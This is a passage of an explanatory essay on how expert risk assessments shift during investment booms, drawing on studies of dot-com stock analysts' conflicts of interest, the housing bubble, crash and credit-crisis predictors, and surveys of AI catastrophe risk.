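# Why expert risk assessments of technology shift during investment booms

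## What it means for risk assessments to move with investment

An investment boom is a period of unusually fast growth in the capital and asset prices attached to a technology or sector. Internet companies had one in the late 1990s, American housing had one in the early 2000s, and artificial intelligence is having one now. During a boom, investors, governments and journalists want to know how dangerous the technology or sector is, but the people best placed to tell them often work for the companies involved, take fees from them or hope to build a career around them. This raises the question of whether the risks that experts report change with investment, and if so, how.

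Experts sometimes sound calmer about a technology during an investment boom because they have a financial incentive to be reassuring. They might also sound calmer because the technology has become safer, because they have sincerely talked themselves into optimism, because they keep their worries private, or because the more worried experts have left the profession. Any of these could produce the same published risk estimate. The estimate could also rise, since a boom that speeds up a technology's development may give experts good reason to worry more.

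Policymakers rely on risk estimates, particularly when they have little other evidence, so if the estimates shift as investment grows, the rules based on them will shift too. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is hardly any empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, so experts give their best guesses at its probability. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, the professors William Sutherland and Mark Burgman complain that policymakers "use expert evidence as though it were data" without testing it as they would test data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, and MIT Sloan, summarising the results, compared the experts' probabilities with standard thresholds for tolerable risk. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Lohn's brief, describes a European process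 in which AI developers themselves estimate the probability and severity of each risk they have identified in their own models.

### Investment risk, systemic risk and hazard risk

People use the word "risk" for at least three different things in these debates, and they slide between them without noticing.

Investment risk is the chance that investors will lose their money. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was talking mainly about this risk when he warned of market shocks from AI (Dina, 2026, *'Not everybody always wins'*). By then, the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt for the year.

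Systemic risk is the chance that losses in one market spread through the financial system and the economy. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), written after the G20 governments asked for a definition following the 2008 crisis, defines a systemic event as a disruption to the flow of financial services that comes from damage to the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy. A footnote distinguishes this from investment risk. A collapse in an asset's price can make its owners poorer, and cut their spending, without being systemic. It becomes systemic when it interrupts a financial service, for instance when banks with weakened balance sheets lend less. By this definition, an expert who called systemic risk low can be right even if shareholders lose nearly everything.

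The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) raises the concern that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which ties institutions together and makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. According to Dow Jones Newswires' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that AI-related bond issuance by the largest technology firms will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all issuance by investment-grade companies.

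Hazard risk is the chance that a technology physically or socially harms people, whether or not they invested in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked about this risk without reference to share prices. Respondents were asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The Bank of England also treats the hazards of advanced AI separately from its financing, citing recent incidents in which AI agents proved hard to align and control. But hazards and financial risks can make each other worse, and the Bank thinks that cyber and operational risks from AI have become a more prominent threat to financial stability.

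The term "systemic risk" can cause confusion. In the EU AI Act, it means the risk that very capable general-purpose models will have a large effect on the European market, including through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Most of that is hazard risk, which has little to do with what central bankers mean by the term. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category, which adds to the confusion.

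Survey questions can also mix the kinds. The Delphi study of 272 experts (in which participants reconsider their answers over several rounds) gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of "catastrophic" harm, though these are very different events. As more capital goes into a technology during a boom, more of the things that can go wrong with it will cost $100 billion. An expert could therefore reasonably raise an estimate on such a question without thinking that anybody has become more likely to die.

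Most of the evidence about experts in booms concerns investment risk and systemic risk, because finance has records of who forecast what, who paid them and what happened next. AI safety is mainly about hazard risk. Findings about how people respond to fees, rising prices and career pressure may well apply there too, but there is no reason to expect the effects to be the same size, and they could be larger or smaller. A bank that misjudges its mortgages eventually bears part of the loss, whereas if a developer misjudges a hazard, most of the harm may fall on strangers, which suggests that evidence from finance understates the problem. But a researcher may care more about avoiding deaths than an analyst cares about protecting a client's portfolio, which would make the effects smaller.

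### Four ways an average can move

Suppose a survey reports the average risk that a group of experts assign to some bad outcome. A simple sum accounts for that figure:

average stated risk = weighted average over experts of (warranted estimate + bias in belief + gap between belief and statement)

The warranted estimate is the probability an expert would arrive at by weighing the evidence available to them with no stake in the answer. Bias in belief is the difference between the warranted estimate and the probability the expert privately believes. The last term is the difference between that private belief and the probability the expert reports. The weights add up to one, and anyone outside the group has a weight of zero.

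Suppose an expert's evidence warrants a risk estimate of 10%. Working in a thriving industry, the expert has come to believe the risk is 7%, and tells a survey it is 5%. The bias is −3 percentage points and the gap between belief and report is −2, which together account for the 5-point difference between the evidence and the survey answer.

Suppose a panel's average risk estimate falls from 10% to 5% during a boom. The right response depends on why it fell. If the warranted estimate fell, because engineers made the technology safer or new evidence came in, regulators should relax a little. If experts still believe 10% but say 5%, an anonymous survey might recover the higher figure. Anonymity won't correct a sincere bias, because experts who have persuaded themselves that the risk is 5% will report 5% either way. If the average fell only because pessimists left the panel, whoever runs the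 survey has to find them and ask them too.

In *Bubbles, Human Judgment, and Expert Opinion*, Shiller (2002) suggests two possible reasons why expert assessments shift during booms. Wishful thinking, the tendency to overestimate the probability of an outcome one wants, distorts what experts believe. Fear of being marginalised by colleagues stops experts from voicing doubts in committee discussions, even when they still hold them. Writing just after the dot-com crash, Shiller concluded that experts often join speculative bubbles along with everyone else.

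Changes in an expert group's membership have a close parallel in share prices. *DotCom Mania*, by Ofek and Richardson, starts from models in which a price is a weighted average of investors' beliefs. Pessimists normally pull the average down by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Internet shares were hard to borrow, so many pessimists could not bet against them and optimists set the price. This changed when lockups expired, ending the agreements that stop insiders from selling for a time after a company lists its shares. Less enthusiastic owners could then sell, and over the following six months prices fell by as much as 33% relative to the index. A survey of experts similarly leaves out the views of people who were not invited. Lohn cites a 250-fold difference in one study, where a "skeptical" group put the chance of existential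 catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%, so the choice of whom to invite could matter a great deal.

The parts of the sum can also cancel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey the median expert put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If investment speeds up progress, then, an unbiased expert should probably become more worried, and an average that stays flat through a boom might be hiding a good deal of bias. (Surveys often report medians, for which the terms do not add up exactly. The same four things can move a median, however.)

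The weakest point of this accounting is the warranted estimate. Lohn illustrates the difficulty with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star, so the evidence positively supports a probability of 1/6 for rolling one. The faces you have seen suggest 1/3. All three hidden faces might have stars, so a probability as high as 4/6 is plausible. Two experts who gave different answers from this same evidence need not be biased. Lohn thinks that this kind of ignorance, more than randomness, dominates questions about AI catastrophe. The abstract of *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* makes a blunter distinction, between topics where some experts know enough to make informed predictions and topics where no such experts exist. On the second kind of topic, it is hard to say how biased anyone is.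 It is easier to say whether one group's answers shifted more than another's, and the useful studies mostly do that.

### What would show that money caused the shift

A correlation over time between investment and experts' average risk assessment is not enough to show that investment caused the change. During the AI boom, capital, the abilities of the systems and the number of people who call themselves AI experts have all grown together, so any of these could explain a trend in the average. Three pieces of evidence would narrow down the cause.

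One method is to survey the same people repeatedly. This keeps the group's membership fixed, so any change in their answers must come from a change in what they believe or in how they report it.

Another is a comparison group that sees the same evidence but lacks the financial stake. If news about the technology moves both groups equally, it drops out when one change is subtracted from the other:

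change among experts with the stake − change among experts without it = change in bias and gap due to the stake

Comparing the risk assessments of experts with and without a personal stake isolates the effect of that stake only if both groups have the same information, and insiders usually claim to know more. The comparison also misses any bias the two groups share. If rising prices have made everyone more optimistic, as Shiller's account would suggest, the shared optimism cancels out along with the effect of news, and the comparison can show no difference even during a general mania.

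That is one reason to check forecasts against outcomes. If insiders grew calmer because they knew more, their forecasts should turn out better than those of outsiders, and if their stake misled them, the forecasts should turn out worse. Testing this takes many forecasts, because an expert who gave a 10% chance to something that never happened may have estimated the risk correctly. Stock recommendations and bond ratings number in the thousands, but nobody will ever build a track record of forecasting events that kill a tenth of humanity. The best substitute is a record on smaller and nearer questions, such as annual losses from cybercrime, which the same panel of AI experts also forecasts and the FBI reports.

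None of this separates what experts believe from what they say. For that, a researcher needs to see them act on their beliefs in private, with their own money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used public records to trace the personal home purchases and sales of midlevel managers who attended the main industry conference on securitisation (the business of bundling loans into bonds) in 2006. A manager might have had professional reasons to praise mortgage bonds while expecting a crash, but would have had no such reason to buy a second house. The comparison groups were lawyers outside real estate and stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and presumably had good years too, so a difference in house-buying between them and the managers would not simply reflect bonuses.

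The managers showed little sign of having seen the crash coming, but Cheng and colleagues note several limits to this finding. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their housing choices are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime lending in particular. They might also have hedged in ways that property records do not show, such as shorting housing stocks. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available, in which case missing it does not prove bias. And because people choose their jobs, even a good comparison group differs from the insiders in more than what they had at stake. Still, few studies of experts in a boom get this close to private belief, and an equivalent for AI researchers would be very hard to design because there is no obvious purchase they would avoid if they were worried.

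### The two financial episodes

Internet shares returned over 1000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost all of those gains by the end of 2000, according to Ofek and Richardson. The Nasdaq, the most technology-heavy American index, rose 86% in 1999 alone, according to Goldman Sachs. It peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and fell to a low of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002 (Associated Press, 2013), a drop of about 78%. It did not set a new record until April 2015 (Fortune, 2015).

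House prices across 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 on the index that Cheng and colleagues use, and those in Los Angeles rose by over 170%. Haver Analytics' *Home Prices Fell 20% Indicates Case-Shiller* (2008) dates the 20-city peak to July 2006 and shows that prices had fallen 20% from it by August 2008. The US housing regulator, FHFA, dates the start of the financial crisis to the third quarter of 2007 and the start of the recession to the fourth. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. By the end of 2011, the 20-city index had lost over 30%.

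## When a boom changes the risk or carries news about it

A boom can change the risk estimate that the evidence supports, even if experts are neither biased nor reticent. It could change the risk itself, since a technology that most firms rely on can damage an economy in ways that one confined to a laboratory cannot. It could also give experts new information, because people who invest large sums in a technology have usually looked into it first, and an expert would be foolish to ignore what they seem to have concluded. Anyone who wants to blame money for a shift in expert opinion has to address these possibilities first.

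### How adoption changes a technology's risk

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built an influential model in which a boom changes the risk. (FARFE, a foundation that promotes research in financial economics, gave the paper its Ross Prize in 2025.) The model economy runs on an old technology when a new one appears. Nobody knows how much more productive the new one is, or whether it is more productive at all. Switching the whole economy over is irreversible, so people try the technology on a small scale and watch. They adopt it everywhere only if their best estimate of the productivity gain exceeds a threshold:

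threshold = −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Here κ is the share of capital that the economy loses in converting, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ² is their remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A increases with the time left to use the technology. People therefore demand a bigger expected gain when converting would lose more capital or when they know less about the gain. With the paper's main settings, the whole economy adopts only about 2% of new technologies.

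While the new sector is small, a failure hurts hardly anyone outside it, and an investor with a broad portfolio barely notices. As adoption nears, the same uncertainty begins to affect everybody's income. Economists call this systematic risk, the part of investment risk that diversification cannot remove. It can arise even if no bank stops lending.

Good news about the technology has two opposing effects on share prices. It raises expected profits, but it also makes economy-wide adoption more likely, and investors want a higher return for holding a risk they cannot diversify. Pástor and Veronesi found that the profit effect is stronger early on and the risk effect is stronger later, so prices rise and then fall even though investors behave rationally. Across all 50,000 of their simulated histories, investors earned on average what they had expected. The bubble shape appears only when one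 selects the histories in which the technology succeeded. People who study the internet or the railways make more or less the same selection, because those technologies succeeded.

Some of the dot-com data fit. The Nasdaq's beta, which measures how much the index tends to move when the rest of the market moves 1%, rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. Pástor and Veronesi also found a sharp rise in the beta of American railway shares in the 1850s.

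Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the crash depends on an artificial assumption. In the simpler version of the model, society decides whether to adopt on one preset date and never gets another chance. Just before that date, a small piece of good news can change the outlook from "never" to "now", and systematic risk jumps. If people can adopt whenever they like, good news only brings the expected date forward a little at a time. Gutierrez and Ready show this with an approximation:

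log price ≈ log price if adoption happened today + (expected wait ÷ time remaining) × A²γσ²

Good news can therefore cause a crash only if the expected wait for adoption suddenly shortens, which doesn't happen when timing is flexible. In the main calibration, prices rise until adoption. Pástor and Veronesi had also examined flexible timing and thought their conclusions held, but they plotted the ratio of market value to book value, which can fall while prices are still rising. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a bubble with flexible timing only by choosing settings they consider implausible.

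Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the pattern the model requires, in which prices fall while profitability is still improving. Prices and profitability instead fell together in the dot-com crash and rose together in the AI boom up to December 2025, although about 70% of firms were by then using AI in some way and the pattern should arguably have begun. They admit that nobody can measure the probability of economy-wide adoption precisely, so the AI comparison is partly a matter of judgment.

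The objection seems right about the crash, but systematic risk still rises as adoption approaches when timing is flexible, though more smoothly. Meanwhile, people keep learning, so their uncertainty about the technology itself shrinks. An unbiased analyst in 1999 could have become more confident that the internet worked and more worried about what a disappointment would do to everyone's savings. Either view could be a fair answer to a question about "risk". The model does not, however, justify becoming calmer about the wider economy's exposure as adoption spreads.

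### What an expert can learn from other people's investment

In *Wall Street and Silicon Valley*, Angeletos and co-authors study a feedback between financial markets and companies. Traders treat high total investment as good news about profitability, so it raises share prices, which encourages companies to invest more. Each side learns from the other, which is reasonable when information about a new technology is scattered among many people. But the feedback amplifies errors that many of them share, and it dampens the response to real changes in profitability.

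How much an expert should learn from a crowd of investors depends on how many of them did their own research. Suppose the expert starts at even odds on whether a technology will be profitable. Five investors study it independently, each with a 70% chance of reaching the right answer, and all five invest. Each decision is 7/3 times as likely if the technology will be profitable as if it won't, so the odds become (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.6%. If only the first investor did any research and the other four copied, their decisions add no evidence and the probability is only 70%.

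An outsider sees five investments in both cases. If the expert initially considers independent research and copying equally likely, the right estimate is about 74%, much closer to the lower figure than the higher one. Five independent researchers would usually have disagreed, so the fact that all five invested suggests copying.

*Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) shows how this sort of confusion can produce a whole boom and bust. In its model, each entrepreneur gets a private signal about a new technology, but the signals share a common error, which could come from a widely advertised benchmark test that overstates the technology's quality. Every period, the entrepreneurs also see roughly how many others have adopted. If the technology is poor but the shared error is large and favourable, many adopt at once. Errors like this are rare, so the others reasonably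 conclude that the technology is probably good, and more of them adopt.

At the height of the boom, almost everyone adopts the technology, whatever their private signal. The number of adopters then reveals very little, because too few people hold out to noticeably change the total. But entrepreneurs know the boom might be a false positive, and they grow more suspicious as adoption keeps falling short of what an excellent technology would have attracted. Eventually the most doubtful drop out. Adoption then depends on private signals again, so it becomes more informative, and confidence in the technology collapses quickly. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel argue that fewer people should adopt during booms than choose to, because those who follow the crowd deprive everyone else of information.

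A larger version of the model, fitted to the dot-com period, broadly reproduced the boom and bust. The fit used the spread of opinion among professional forecasters to set how much private information people had. Rational herding could therefore have caused the episode, though other kinds of shared optimism might have produced similar data. Rational herding differs from reputational herding, in which people stick with a consensus they may privately doubt.

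Everyone in the model reasons soundly and without bias from the available evidence, yet they all make the same error. A shared error among experts during a boom is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest.

Investment is also limited as evidence about risk, because investors want to know whether a technology will make money for them. They have a financial reason to care about injuries to people who never bought it only so far as courts, regulators or angry customers will make the company pay, and shareholders normally cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Heavy investment in a chemical plant is evidence that somebody expects to sell the chemical, but it provides very little information about what might leak. Heavy investment may even be bad news, as the higher catastrophe estimates for rapid AI progress suggest. An AI researcher would be mistaken to worry less about catastrophe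 merely because investors were enthusiastic, unless the money was paying for work on safety.

### How often run-ups end in crashes

Expert assessments of investment risk can at least be checked against the historical record. The economist Eugene Fama has long denied that a doubling of an industry's share prices is alone a warning, arguing that nobody can reliably predict when a "bubble" will end.

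In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this on American industries from 1926 to 2014 and on industry sectors in other countries from 1985. They looked for industries whose shares had risen by a given amount over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. They counted a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years as a crash.

| Minimum rise over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | International run-ups | Share that crashed |
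|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | | 14% | | 24% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. After the 40 American run-ups of at least 100%, shares rose by another 7% on average in the first year and had lost that gain after two. Some industries kept rising. Healthcare shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65% a year for three more years. Where a crash came, prices first rose by another 30% on average, so an investor who correctly predicted it and bet against the shares immediately could still have lost a lot of money.

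Greenwood and colleagues also found that the run-ups that ended in crashes tended to have rising volatility, more companies issuing new shares, faster gains among younger firms and prices that rose more steeply towards the end. In the American data, sales growth did not help to distinguish these run-ups from the ones that didn't crash, which weakens the case for justifying a high price by an industry's fast-growing sales.

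The percentages are less precise than they look because many of the run-ups happened at the same time. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities count as separate run-ups in 1928 and 1929, and the dot-com boom also contributes several industries. The 21 American crashes in the 100% row fall into about eight distinct periods. The international data help, but many of those sectors boomed and crashed in the same global episodes.

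Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, are more sceptical about predicting crashes. Checking month by month, they counted 394 occasions when the American market as a whole had risen by at least half in three years. Within five years, 144 of these were followed by another gain of that size and only 50 by a complete reversal. Of the 65 occasions when the market had doubled in three years, 7 were followed by another doubling and 10 by a reversal. Many of these occasions overlap, so one historical event can be counted many times. Goetzmann and his colleagues warn that exact odds from so few events "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence".

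Goetzmann and colleagues repeated the earlier study for individual industries with data to 2024, and again with separate data from 1871 to 1938, and got closely matching results. Crashes were more common after booms, but among industries that had doubled in a single year, further booms were more common too. Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that a boom mainly predicts volatility. Greenwood and colleagues had found that after a boom, the odds shifted towards losses, without a matching rise in the chance of further large gains. They had also found that a run-up predicted crashes even among industries that had been equally volatile beforehand. The two teams measured booms over different periods and used different thresholds for a crash, which may explain some of the disagreement.

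They do agree that a crash is more likely after a large industry run-up than at an ordinary time. An analyst who lowers an estimate of crash risk while prices double therefore needs specific good news strong enough to outweigh the historical record. Whether analysts' forecasts at price peaks met that standard is a separate question. The record gives much less support for claims to know that a particular boom is about to end.

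### Booms financed by credit

The evidence for systemic risk is stronger, at least when borrowing has financed the boom. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. It identified periods when three-year growth in business debt relative to GDP was in the top fifth of the record and three-year growth in share prices was in the top third, or when household debt and house prices met the same thresholds. A financial crisis followed within three years about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 7% when neither debt nor prices were growing quickly.

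This warning sign had appeared in the three years before 32 of the 50 crises, but also before 262 of the 1,231 country-years in which no crisis began. A looser threshold would have caught 81% of the crises, but it would also have given false alarms in most of the country-years without one. Hanson (2026), in *"Overheating" in Kredit Markets*, compares someone using the indicators to a forest ranger who sees that the undergrowth is dry and knows that a fire is more likely than usual, but not when lightning will strike.

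The warning requires only statistics on debt and prices, so an economist could have worried about American housing without inside knowledge of mortgage bonds. The 40% figure came later, so it would be unfair to expect economists in 2006 to have known it. But Hanson traces research on credit growth as a warning of crises back to at least 2002. Predictions from credit growth alone are weaker, however.

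A credit boom can also make lending safer for a while. In Hanson's account, lenders see few recent defaults and offer cheap credit. Struggling borrowers can then refinance their old debts, which keeps defaults low. Over a longer period, cheap credit encourages everyone to borrow more, until bad luck sets off a wave of defaults. A lender who reports falling defaults during the boom is correct, and the near-term risk has fallen, but the risk a few years out has risen.

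In April 2026, Hanson found the American indicators mixed. Total credit was not growing especially fast, and the quality of borrowers had not generally declined. But the extra interest that risky companies paid on their bonds was very low, at a level last seen between 2004 and 2006. Lending had also moved rapidly into private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. Hanson thought the chance of a systemic crisis was remote but saw a growing risk of ordinary trouble in credit markets. The main credit measure covers three years of growth, so a surge of borrowing by AI companies could take time to show up in it.

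## Pay tied to favourable opinions among dot-com stock analysts

Stock analysts in the 1990s offer a good test of whether money biased experts' judgments of investment risk. Many of them rated the same companies and saw the same news, and databases recorded the date of each opinion. But they had different amounts to gain, because their employers depended to very different degrees on fees from the companies being rated.

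### How a "buy" rating earned money

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokerages and publish research for investors. They forecast companies' earnings, set target share prices and rate the shares on a scale that usually runs from "strong buy" to "strong sell". Their employers make money from this work indirectly.

The clearest case is an initial public offering, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. The company pays a bank, the lead underwriter, to investigate it, set the offer price and find buyers. Once the shares are trading, the company expects the bank's analyst to write about it and keep investors interested. American rules in the early 1990s stopped underwriters from commenting on a newly listed company's value for 25 days after the offering. After that, the analyst could issue a "buy" recommendation. A satisfied company might then hire the same bank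 for its next share issue or merger, earning the bank another fee.

Michaely and Womack (1999) report in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that analysts' pay depended partly on their reputation with investors, particularly their place in an annual magazine poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. It also depended on the revenue they brought in. Analysts who helped to win underwriting work typically got bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not, and they were more likely to reach the top ranks of the bank. An internal Morgan Stanley memo set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

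Companies also benefited from favourable ratings. Earlier work by Womack found that a new "buy" rating typically raised a share's price by about 3% on the day and doubled its trading volume. About 75% of executives surveyed about taking their companies public in the 1990s called the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. It is less clear that favourable ratings won this work for banks, since later research by Ljungqvist and co-authors found that optimistic recommendations did not generally help a bank become lead underwriter, though they sometimes helped it win a junior role.

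Banks with a brokerage business had another reason to favour optimistic ratings. They earned commissions when clients traded, and a "buy" can appeal to any investor, while a "sell" mostly interests people who already own the shares.

### Analysts rating their own bank's clients

Affiliated analysts work for a firm that also does investment banking for the company they rate. Their advice might be worse because of the conflict of interest, or better because their bank had examined the company closely. Michaely and Womack tested this on 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations in the first year after the offerings and compared those from the lead underwriter's analysts with the rest. Returns in the table are relative to shares of similar-sized companies.

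| | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Average return in the 30 days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Average return in the three days around the announcement | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Average return from the announcement to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The affiliated analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is consistent with trying to prop up the price. Over the following year, their picks underperformed those of unaffiliated analysts by about 18 percentage points, or 15.5 points after adjusting for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation. At twelve of the fourteen largest underwriters, analysts' picks did better when the offering was another bank's than when it was their own, so the conflicted banks had not simply hired worse analysts.

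*Conflict or Credibility* argues that conflicted research helped the market, because legal liability made it costly for companies to communicate good inside information directly, whereas they could signal it credibly through a favourable report from their bank's analyst. If that had been the main effect in 1990 and 1991, the underwriters' picks should have done better than other analysts' picks, but they did not.

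Poor advice from affiliated analysts could still have been sincere. A company may hire the bank that values it most highly, and that bank's analyst will then tend to be too optimistic from the start. Analysts may also see their own bank's offerings as special, or stick to the valuation they formed before the sale. Michaely and Womack could not use price data to distinguish these explanations from deliberate bias, so they described their results to 31 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Twenty-three of the 26 who replied, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, chose deliberate bias over honest overvaluation by the winning bank. The bankers had little reason to incriminate their own industry, but a poll of colleagues' suspicions cannot establish what the analysts believed.

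### The effect of the boom

Those offerings came well before the dot-com boom, so the conflict of interest did not depend on a boom. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter*, examined whether it grew stronger during one, using 110,493 recommendations that 4,089 analysts issued between 1994 and 2003. Only about 5% of these were "sell" or "strong sell".

Agrawal and Chen measured the conflict of interest by the share of revenue that an analyst's employer earned from investment banking. A company may choose a bank because the bank's analyst already likes the company, but this measure avoids that problem because one analyst's opinion of one stock hardly changes the bank's overall revenue mix. The measure also captures the hope of winning new clients. They then compared each recommendation with the median for the same stock, adjusting for the analyst's experience, workload and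 reputation.

Analysts at banks that relied more on investment banking made more favourable recommendations. An increase of 12 percentage points (one standard deviation) in investment banking's share of revenue raised the chance of an above-median recommendation by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of about 26%. The coefficient behind this estimate fell from 0.51 between January 1996 and March 2000 to 0.31 between then and the end of 2003. Scaling the average effect in proportion gives roughly 1.8 percentage points during the boom and 1.1 afterwards.

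The bias was clearly stronger in the boom, but it was small. This may be partly because a comparison with the median opinion misses any optimism that analysts at all the banks shared.

### Optimism and the money companies raised

Bradshaw, Richardson and Sloan (2006), in *The relation between corporate financing activities, analysts' forecasts and stock returns*, could pick up shared optimism because they compared forecasts with what later happened. They linked the errors to the amount of capital each company was raising. They calculated:

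net external financing = (cash from selling shares − buybacks − dividends) + (new borrowing − repayments)

They divided this by each company's average total assets and sorted the companies into ten groups each year. The analysts' forecasts ran from 1975 to 2000, but recommendations and target prices were available only from 1993.

Analysts were too optimistic about most companies, and more so about those raising money. Four months after the end of the financing year, their earnings forecasts for the companies raising the most were too high by about 4% of the share price, compared with 2% for the companies returning the most to investors. For a $50 share, those errors would be $2 and $1 of annual earnings. Long-term growth forecasts were too high by as much as 14 percentage points a year for the companies raising the most, and by a steady 4 points or so for those returning the most. Average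 recommendations peaked at around 4.3 on a five-point scale for the companies raising the most and stayed near 3.8 for those returning the most.

An earlier version of the paper found a starker contrast in target prices, which were on average 80% too high for companies issuing securities and 20% too high for those buying them back. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, covered that version in 2003.

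The optimism also varied with whether the company was issuing debt or shares. When companies borrowed, analysts overestimated their earnings over the next year or two, which matter to lenders. When companies sold shares, analysts overestimated long-term growth as well.

Bradshaw and colleagues then compared analysts whose employers had led a company's financing that year with analysts whose employers had not. After accounting for how much the company was raising, they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' target prices or recommendations. Unaffiliated analysts were also overly optimistic about the same companies. Money may still have influenced them, because their banks might have been hoping to win the next deal. Unaffiliated analysts are therefore a poor stand-in for disinterested ones, and studies that compare them with affiliated analysts may understate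 the total bias.

But causation could run the other way. Managers may choose to sell securities when analysts and investors are already too enthusiastic. Shares of the companies that raised the most had beaten those of similar-sized companies by about 90% over the five years ending in the financing year, and rising prices can make even analysts with no conflict of interest optimistic. Analysts may also choose to follow companies they sincerely admire. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that any of these explanations could contribute. They point out that the excess optimism persisted after analysts knew about the financing, but analysts who sincerely admired the companies could also have remained too optimistic.

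Researchers also disagree about how the financing affected share prices. Bradshaw and colleagues found that the companies returning the most money to investors outperformed those raising the most by 15.5% over the following year, and concluded that firms sell securities when they are overpriced. *Weighing the Evidence on the Relation between External Corporate Financing Activities* reports that the link between financing and later returns is no longer significant after controlling for accruals, the part of reported earnings that has not arrived as cash. That weakens the case for mispricing caused by financing in particular, but the analysts' forecasts still contained errors.

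Bradshaw and colleagues found no sign that the link between financing and analyst bias differed across periods, so the dot-com boom may not have made analysts more responsive to each dollar raised. If more companies raise large sums during a boom, the average forecast will still become more optimistic, because analysts are more optimistic about companies that raise more.

### What analysts said and what they believed

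Analysts' emails gave the most direct evidence that the risks they stated publicly differed from what they believed. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, fined Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch and Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney for privately disparaging shares that they were urging outsiders to buy. Both also received lifetime bans from the securities business. In November 1999 Grubman had upgraded the telephone company AT&T from "hold" to "strong buy", apparently to help his bank win AT&T's business. Two cases are too few to establish how common the practice was.

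Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, looked for a gap between what analysts believed and what they published by comparing their recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely thinks a company will do well should give it both a favourable recommendation and a high forecast. An analyst who wants to please the company has reason to issue a "buy" recommendation but a low forecast shortly before it announces its results, because a low forecast is easier to beat. Investors add to this incentive, because large investors pay close attention to forecasts while small investors respond more to recommendations.

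Malmendier and Shanthikumar used data from 1994 to 2008 and counted analysts as affiliated if their bank had recently underwritten the company's shares. Affiliated analysts gave "buy" or "strong buy" ratings 63% of the time, compared with 54% for unaffiliated analysts. The affiliated analysts' annual earnings forecasts were slightly lower relative to the consensus, but on its own that average difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.17).

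The better test paired a recommendation and a forecast that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. It covered only companies that had recently sold shares and analysts who were affiliated with some companies but not with others. When these analysts were not affiliated with a company, more favourable recommendations came with slightly higher forecasts, though the relationship was not statistically significant. Their forecasts were lower with more favourable recommendations when they were affiliated. The difference between the two cases was significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test, but with the paper's main standard errors it would narrowly miss that level on a two-sided test.

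The affiliated analysts' combination of low earnings forecasts and "buy" ratings is hard to explain as sincere optimism. Their long-term growth forecasts were also lower than those of unaffiliated analysts, so they are unlikely to have been expecting a bad year followed by a good decade. They also kept "strong buy" ratings in place about 40 days longer than unaffiliated analysts did, even though they revised their earnings forecasts at much the same speed.

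Malmendier and Shanthikumar also gave each pair of opinions a score:

two-tongues score = (recommendation − consensus recommendation) − 100 × (earnings forecast − consensus forecast) ÷ share price

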